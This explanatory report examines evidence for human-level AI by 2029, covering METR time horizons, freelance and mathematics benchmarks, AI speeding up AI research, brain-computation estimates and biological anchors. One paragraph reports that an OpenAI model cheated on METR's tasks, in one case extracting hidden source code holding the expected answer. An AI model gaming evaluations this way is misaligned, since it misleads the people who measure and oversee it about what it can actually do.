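Outside researchers have checked the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

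Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the fast growth in time horizons since 2023 could be an artefact of the scale. Later values suggest that this part is small. After the easier range, the horizon grew from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months.

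Cheating has since become as large a problem as saturation. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's 50% horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest is the most relevant to an employer, who needs software that actually works, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had been unable to cheat.

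Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

### Extending the trend to December 2029

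A current horizon and a doubling time can be combined to make a forecast. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 3.1 hours in May 2026, 43 months before December 2029. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would double 10.75 times in that period, growing about 1,720-fold to about 5,300 hours. That is 2.7 years of one person's work at 2,000 hours a year. If it doubled every seven months, it would double only 6.1 times, growing about 71-fold to about 220 hours, or five and a half 40-hour weeks.

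The same calculation for the later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, covers 42 months and starts from a horizon measured at a 50% success rate. Some of the difference from the Mythos Preview result comes from using this lower rate.

| Starting value | December 2029, doubling every 4 months | December 2029, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview: 3.1 hours at 80% | 2.7 working years | 5.5 working weeks |
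| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure: 11.3 hours at 50% | 8 working years | 18 working weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out: 71 hours at 50% | 51 working years | 2.3 working years |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success: 270 hours at 50% | 195 working years | 8.6 working years |

At the 89-day doubling time, even Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour horizon would grow to about 40 working years, an entire career. Nobody has a task that long to test, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to have an 80% chance of completing one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that anyone can say which horizon, if any, would make an AI as useful as a company's human programmers.

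The slow case in the first row is the most informative for judging Kurzweil's date. Employers rarely give a graduate a single assignment longer than five and a half weeks, so even the slower trend would let AI do software tasks as long as most jobs require, though it would still fail one in five of them. If the trend holds at all, task length is unlikely to be what keeps AI from reaching human level by 2029. The doubt is whether AI will be reliable enough and whether it can handle other kinds of work.

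METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the 80% horizon for some office job in May 2026 was just under two minutes, a hundredth of the horizon for software. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the job would trail software by a little over two years and reach about 53 hours by December 2029. At seven months per doubling, it would trail by almost four years and reach only 2.2 hours. The doubling time hardly mattered for software, but it determines whether AI can take over this job by the deadline.

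### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring the work of the graduate working from home. AI agents attempt real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and the score is the share of projects on which evaluators find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

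A success rate can't keep growing sixteenfold because it is capped at 100%, so the odds of success are easier to extrapolate. They rose from 1 to 39 in October 2025 to about 7 to 10 in November 2026, a 27-fold increase in thirteen months. Another increase of that size would bring the success rate to about 95% by the end of 2027. This is a rough guess from two data points, and the last projects, such as a video edit that depends on taste, may be hard in ways the first ones were not. But the success rate could still reach 95% before 2030 even if progress slowed considerably.

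A 41% success rate is less useful to a client than it seems, because the client doesn't know in advance which projects will fail and a person has to check all of them. Freelance work also suits AI better than most jobs do, because each project comes with written instructions and ends with a file. An agent could do well on the whole index and still be unable to hold a job where the instructions come from an old conversation that a colleague only partly remembers.

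### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. On its hardest level, Tier 4, the best model scored about 5% at launch in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the level saturated, meaning its problems can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

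Open problems have no such ceiling, and a model cannot have memorised their answers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. In October, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), using a core algorithm that a Claude model had found without human input.

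In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

AI has therefore passed the experts in at least one field, on work that nobody had prepared as a test, but the standard is to match experts in every field. The proofs are weaker evidence about the others. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end, and no list shows how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can recognise success. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to choices such as which research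 direction to take.

### Reliability and vision

Models that can prove theorems still get some easy questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) from 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when a model had to answer correctly every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

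The exam's questions started from known failures, so its scores are a poor guide to how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary use. The fall from about 97% to 86% is more useful because it shows that one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next, which matters most in long tasks. If a task has 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of finishing is 0.97^50, or about 22%. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes do much better than this, but an agent won't notice a misreading if it repeats it every time it checks.

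Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. This weakness matters in office work whenever the information is in a picture, such as a chart without labels, a floor plan or the screen of an unfamiliar program.

Average scores can hide weaknesses like these. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a visual test of 2,876 questions, divides vision into abilities such as counting, tracing a line and recognising a mirror image. Its semantic recognition category has 201 questions, of which 156 are about colour and only ten are about actions and interactions, such as what one person is doing to another. A model could fail all ten and lose only about five percentage points in the category.

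The same happens with general scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra comes first overall with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for programming would pick the weaker one. Averages are especially unsuitable for Kurzweil's written definition, "any cognitive task", because a system's worst result determines whether it meets that definition.

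### Judgement, context and learning on the job

Most of these tests use tasks that a program can grade, which leaves out much of what people do at work. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still be too confusing for a colleague to maintain.

METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers did not find any of the designs clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a test requires a sense of what is worth finding out, which managers also expect from experienced employees. Models also fell short in Epoch AI's trial in its own office, where those that failed to meet its employee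 standard included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores.

Another gap concerns what workers learn over months on the job. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often be much faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace a day of an experienced employee's work. After half a year, a new hire has learned things such as which customer always pays late and which part of the software is risky to change. A model can read notes from earlier sessions, but its parameters normally stay fixed after training.

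None of the tests above measures this kind of learning, because each task starts from nothing. A suitable test would give an AI and a person the same job for several months and compare how much each improved. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and companies would have replaced the model by the time it ended. As a result, there is much less evidence on learning at work than on mathematics, and confident claims about it in either direction are mostly guesses.

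### Robots and physical work

These measures also leave out physical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving cars, but with less robust data than for software. Driving is the physical job in which machines have advanced furthest. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. But driving is one skill, and Waymo's cars are designed for it and operate in areas the company has prepared. A robot that could replace a plumber or a care worker would need hundreds of skills and would have to use them in unfamiliar homes.

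Practice is also slower for robots. A failed attempt at a proof uses little computing, but a robot needs real time for each attempt and can break things when it fails. Engineers can train robots in simulation, though simulated cloth and wet floors never behave quite like real ones. The mathematics results are therefore weak evidence of how soon robots will do manual work. The case for expecting success by 2029 is much weaker if Kurzweil is held to "anything a human can do" instead of to his written definition.

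### How much AI is speeding up AI research

All these extrapolations assume that progress continues at a known pace, but AI now helps build its successors. METR investigated this inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

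Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. In its main calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

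Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with the same pace before and after it, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

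Faster progress does not show that AI is the cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and says that other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, and forecasters such as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use roughly this calculation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

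The public cannot check the most important part. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding secrets that could help its competitors advance faster. Cotra (2026), who had no access to the full version either, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can therefore check the published calculations behind the 1.9 but have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%.

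Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computation, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a twofold to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find over time. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to her estimate, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

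An experiment gives a smaller but more reliable estimate. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adjusts a trained model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Both groups used AI, so the gain over working without it could be larger. However, the experiment covered only one task with a clear score, and people still directed the work.

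METR (2026) also assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, before its release. METR found that it was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If AI keeps speeding up that research, the doubling time may fall below four months. AI would help less with abilities that nobody knows how to score, since researchers, whether human or AI, need a way to tell whether a change has improved a model.

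## Estimating how much computing a brain does

Kurzweil's date depends on an estimate of how many calculations a human brain does each second. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by around 2020 and the software to take about a decade longer, which gives roughly 2029. Published estimates range from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations a second. Researchers mostly agree on the number of nerve cells and connections but disagree about how much of the remaining biology a computer would have to copy.

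The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, called neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along a fibre that branches out to thousands of other neurons. Each connection is a synapse. When a spike reaches a synapse, it releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. Learning changes how strong the synapses are.

### What Kurzweil wrote

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2×10¹⁶ calculations a second. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second at every connection, as quoted in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Kurzweil gives the same figure, "20 million billion calculations per second", in Edge's *The Singularity*. Some popular accounts say he required only "a trillion operations" a second, or 10¹², but none of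 his estimates since 1999 is that low.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used another method. He took the amount of computing that programs needed to do the work of certain parts of the nervous system, and scaled it up to the whole brain.

| Part | Computing that does its work | How Kurzweil scaled it up | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing in the retina (Moravec's estimate) | 10 million detections of edges and motion a second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ | The brain is 75,000 times heavier | About 10¹⁴ |
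| Regions that locate sounds | 10¹¹ | They hold at least 0.1% of the neurons, so × 1,000 | About 10¹⁴ |
| A piece of the cerebellum with 10,000 neurons | 10⁸, or 10⁴ per neuron | × 10¹¹ neurons | About 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil raised the result to 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side, because brain science was at an early stage. He gave Forbes the same number in August 2005, saying that "10 quadrillion calculations a second" would match all the brain's regions (reprinted in the Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI*, 2005).

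In the 2005 book, Kurzweil also estimated the computing needed to copy a particular person's memories and personality, which he thought might require simulating every synapse. He multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 signals a second, rounded the product to 10¹⁶, and allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for the complicated interactions inside a neuron, which gave 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He called this an upper bound and did not think human-level AI needed that much.

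He later lowered his main estimate to 10¹⁴, the figure he gave in his 2012 book and again in 2024. That is a hundred trillion, so the popular version may have lost the word "hundred". The lower estimate makes his hardware forecast look much better. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100, a GPU for data centres, did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about $10,000. At that price, $1,000 bought a thousandth of a brain's computing power by the 2005 estimate, but a tenth by the 2024 estimate.

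In 2005 Kurzweil argued that such errors hardly matter. If his figure were a thousand times too low, he wrote, the singularity would come about eight years later, and a millionfold error would delay it by about fifteen. He assumed that computing would improve faster and faster. At a steady doubling every sixteen months, the pace he reported in 2024, the millionfold error would delay the singularity by about 27 years.

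Kurzweil took the rough agreement between his three regions as evidence for the method. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in each case he assumed that the program does everything the tissue does. A program that locates sounds may do only part of what the corresponding brain regions do. Scaling by mass also assumes that a gram of cortex computes about as much as a gram of retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than counting synapses for similar reasons, and adds that some newer models of retinal neurons point to higher numbers.

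### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method multiplies four numbers:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per signal

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has 10,000 synapses and spikes once a second, and each signal takes one FLOP, the total is 8.6×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. One FLOP may be enough because a spike mainly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can do that with a single addition. Carlsmith also guesses that the numbers need only 8 bits each.

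Nvidia rates its B200 GPU at about 4.5×10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, equivalent to roughly five brains by this count. El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list of November 2025, sustained 1.8×10¹⁸ FLOP/s with much more precise 64-bit numbers, equivalent to about 2,100 brains. These comparisons cover only arithmetic. A single B200 has far too little memory to store the strengths of 860 trillion synapses, so it could not run such a model.

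Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and used ranges instead of single values. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the signals alone. Allowing for learning and for the process that determines when a neuron fires raised the top of the range to 10¹⁷. He concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

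The firing rate is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* multiplies 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections and 100 spikes a second to get 10¹⁷, then rounds down to 10¹⁶ because neurons don't all fire at their maximum rate. But 100 spikes a second is close to a busy neuron's maximum, and the brain doesn't have enough energy for its neurons to average that rate. Carlsmith cites a calculation that even 1.8 spikes a second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Estimates from recordings can also be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

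The same page lists two lower figures. One, 10¹³·⁵, is the average of two of Moravec's estimates. The other, 10¹¹, is the speed of a good PC in 2007. It represents the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that existing computers were already adequate, which is a belief about software and not a measurement of the brain.

Another method estimates how many signals per second pass between neurons and compares that with how fast supercomputers move data. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses this method to arrive at 10¹⁶ to 3.4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The conversion to FLOP/s depends on the ratio of arithmetic to communication in a few computers, and there's no strong reason to think brains have the same ratio.

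### Why some estimates are a million times higher

In a 2015 blog post comparing the brain with artificial neural networks, the deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated that the brain performs 1.075×10²¹ FLOP/s and concluded that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. He focused on dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can produce small spikes of their own, so he treated each neuron as a small neural network instead of a simple adder. The table compares his factors with the simple count above.

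| Factor | Simple count | Dettmers |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times per second | 1 | 200 |
| Dendrite branches combined with each synapse | 1 | 250 |
| Combinations of recent moments (5 × 5) | 1 | 25 |
| Total, FLOP/s | 8.6×10¹⁴ | 1.075×10²¹ |

The two counts have the same neurons and synapses. The entire gap, a factor of 1.25 million, comes from the last three factors.

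Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, objected to these factors in 2021. Multiplying synapses by branches assumes a separate calculation for every possible pair, even though most pairs match a synapse with a branch it isn't on. A program could instead total the signals on each branch and then combine the branches, so the two numbers should be added. It doesn't need to compare every recent moment with every other one, because it can keep a running record of the neuron's state. Most synapses are also silent at any given moment. For these reasons, Byrnes thought the figure was about 50,000 times too high. He was arguing only against Dettmers's number and declined to offer his own.

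The factor of 200 is a separate problem because Dettmers took it as the average firing rate, and the brain's energy supply allows only about a hundredth of that rate.

Dettmers called his estimate a lower bound because it leaves out learning, chemical signalling between proteins, changes in gene activity, and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some of these affect how people think, but Carlsmith points out that a process inside a cell can matter to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. For example, billions of proteins may maintain a synapse's strength, while a computer stores that strength as one number.

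Researchers can't yet settle how much detail a model of the brain needs, and Carlsmith found that experts tend to start from different assumptions. Some begin with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed. Others assume that all the detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't. Even perfect data might not resolve this disagreement soon. Two researchers used standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 1970s microprocessor, which they could observe completely. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how it processed information.

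The widest range comes from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, of whole brain emulation, meaning a working copy of a brain in software. They estimated the computing needed at several levels of detail, and Carlsmith reports their estimates as follows.

| What the computer copies | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| The average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| The spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
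| The cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ |
| The states of groups of proteins | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The way the program is written can change the estimate a thousandfold. A simulation that updates 10¹⁵ synapses every thousandth of a second does 10¹⁸ updates a second. One that updates each synapse only when a spike arrives there, on average once a second, does 10¹⁵. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. However, they were considering how to copy a brain, which is a stricter aim than matching what a brain can do.

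### What brain simulations have reproduced

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer.

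Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations run on large GPU clusters now approach the human brain in number of neurons. The simulated neurons are heavily simplified, and their connections can't match those of a real person because nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole human brain. Memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does.

Other groups simulate a smaller brain in more detail. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The human brain has nearly ten thousand times as many neurons. Fugaku does about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so simulating a human brain in the same detail would probably take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. That makes figures like Dettmers's believable as estimates of the computing needed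 for a detailed simulation, though not for thinking.

Human-scale simulations can produce activity that resembles recordings from real brains, but none has held a conversation or solved a problem. Dettmers argued in 2015 that a simulated visual system would help to show how much computing vision takes if it could recognise objects, but not if it merely produced realistic activity. Most models still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and few connect the simulated brain to a body.

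Work on small animals shows that the main obstacle to simulating a brain is a lack of data, not computing speed. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. According to Carlsmith, no simulated worm in 2020 behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025 models could reproduce some specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain could reproduce activity in circuits that scientists already understood. A single GPU can simulate a nervous system of that size. But no method has recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly each connection acts.

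### Twenty watts and ten terawatts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb uses. This limits how much computing it can do. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is

1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10⁻²¹ joules

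A watt is one joule per second, so 20 watts could erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives 1.6×10²² because it uses a smaller energy per bit, but the difference hardly matters here.

This ceiling is only a few times higher than Dettmers's 10²¹. If the brain really performed that many operations per second, each could erase no more than about six bits, and the brain would have to be close to the most efficient computer that physics allows. Real neurons are far less efficient than that. The ceiling is not strict, because some kinds of computing avoid erasing information and a digital computer may need several operations to simulate one event in a cell. It is still a good reason to doubt that doing a brain's work takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s or more.

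The brain's energy use also directly supports the lower counts. Sandberg describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier in which a spike uses about 10⁻¹⁰ joules, so 100 billion neurons firing once a second use 10 watts. Passing a signal across a synapse takes about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, so 10¹⁵ synapses each receiving one signal a second use another 10 watts. The total of 20 watts matches the brain's actual power use. If each neuron fired 200 times a second, the total would be 4,000 watts.

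In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued from energy use that human-level machines were far away. He wrote that a computer with the brain's storage and processing power, built with the electronics of the day, would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of what all humanity consumed. He estimated that the brain uses 10 watts, which made computers a trillion times less efficient. If efficiency doubled every three years, closing that gap would take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

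Krauss gave no figure for the brain's computing, so Sandberg inferred one from the 10 terawatts. Computers in use at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4×10²⁰ operations a second, far more than most estimates for the brain. Krauss had also assumed slow progress in energy efficiency. Sandberg cited a doubling time of 1.57 years, which cuts the 120 years to 63. A good GPU of 2016 used about 600 times less energy per operation than the average computer.

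Chips have improved a great deal since then. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts at full speed, so the simple count's 8.6×10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 190 watts, ten times what a brain uses. Even 4×10²⁰ operations a second would take about 90 megawatts, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Krauss's 10 terawatts. Cooling and the many extra chips needed for memory would add to these figures, so the brain's real advantage is more than tenfold, but Krauss's figure would still be far too high.

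Sandberg also questioned whether AI needs to do as much computing as the brain. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and billions of neural signals, while a computer does it in microseconds. Even programs that imitate neurons can often use simpler models. One detailed model of a neuron needs about 1,200 FLOP for each simulated millisecond, while a simpler one that produces similar spikes needs 13.

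### What a brain's worth of computing can settle

Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge. Counting the bricks in an old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough for human-level thought, but not that this much is necessary.

Foresight Institute estimates that a person doing arithmetic with pencil and paper performs about one operation every hundred seconds, although their brain may do 10¹⁵ a second. Brains did not evolve to do long division, tax law or programming. For some tasks, a machine may therefore need much less computing than a brain uses, but for others, such as recognising what is happening in a crowded room, it may need as much or more.

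Enough computing does not by itself produce human-level AI. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the supercomputer Fugaku had the speed of 400 brains in 2020, but nobody knew how to make it think like one. Kurzweil accepted in 2005 that hardware alone would not be enough. Better software can also make up for worse hardware, and better hardware for worse software, so human-level AI could arrive before or after computers match the brain.

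The estimates are still useful for checking claims that the hardware is far too slow. This table shows how many B200 chips it would take to match each estimate, counting only arithmetic.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | B200 chips for one brain |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 10¹⁴ | 0.02 |
| Simple count of signals at synapses | 8.6×10¹⁴ | 0.2 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for doing what a brain does | 10¹⁶ | 2 |
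| Top of Carlsmith's range for signals and learning | 10¹⁷ | 22 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, for copying a particular person | 10¹⁹ | 2,200 |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 1.075×10²¹ | 240,000 |

Huang said that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips. Even if each counts as only one B200, that is 4.5×10²⁰ operations a second, equal to 4,500 brains at the top of Carlsmith's range. It is also nearly half the figure that Dettmers thought would put human-level AI out of reach for the century. His objection that programs run far below a machine's rated speed, because chips spend so much time waiting for data, is still fair. But if he is right about the brain and a machine has to copy every dendrite, the likely result by 2029 is human-level AI that is extremely expensive to run. If the lower estimates are right, companies already have enough raw speed to run thousands of human-level AIs and lack only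 the software.

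## Estimating how much computing the training takes

A computer as fast as a brain could at best run a human-level AI that already exists. Creating one takes far more computation, because it has to be trained on a huge amount of data.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To read or write one token, a typical model does about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training it does about six, because it also has to work out how to change each parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, the totals are

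training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹² = 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP

one answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000 = 2×10¹⁴ FLOP

Training this model takes as much computation as generating six billion answers with it. Companies therefore train models on much larger machines than they need to run them. According to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about AI forecasts, training OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years.

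Kurzweil's calculation covers only the computing needed to run a human-level AI. He estimated when $1,000 would buy hardware as fast as a human brain and expected brain research to supply the software, so he didn't need to estimate how much computing training would take. Developers now create AI software by training it, so a company could own enough chips to run a human-level AI but too few to train one.

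### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to fill this gap is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as people. She used six reference points, or anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

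| Anchor | How Cotra calculated it | Training, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds of growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10¹⁵ parameters, feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10¹⁵ parameters, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10¹⁵ parameters, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
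| Genome | 7.5×10⁸ parameters, slow feedback | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP/s each | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the chance that none of the anchors is right.

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra started from a brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and raised it to 10¹⁶ because she judged human designs to be about ten times less efficient than natural ones. At 10 FLOP/s per parameter, that gives 10¹⁵ parameters. She then used results from earlier machine-learning projects to estimate how much training a model that large would need. The amount depends on the "horizon", which here means how long it takes to find out whether an action was good. A gambler at a slot machine finds out within a second, while the founder of a company may wait ten years. This horizon is a different quantity from METR's time horizon.

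The last two anchors, based on the genome and on evolution, are stranger. The genome anchor treats DNA as a compact program that grows into a brain, on the theory that evolution selected among such programs rather than among brain designs directly. The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. It treats every animal as a nematode, because these tiny worms are so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total.

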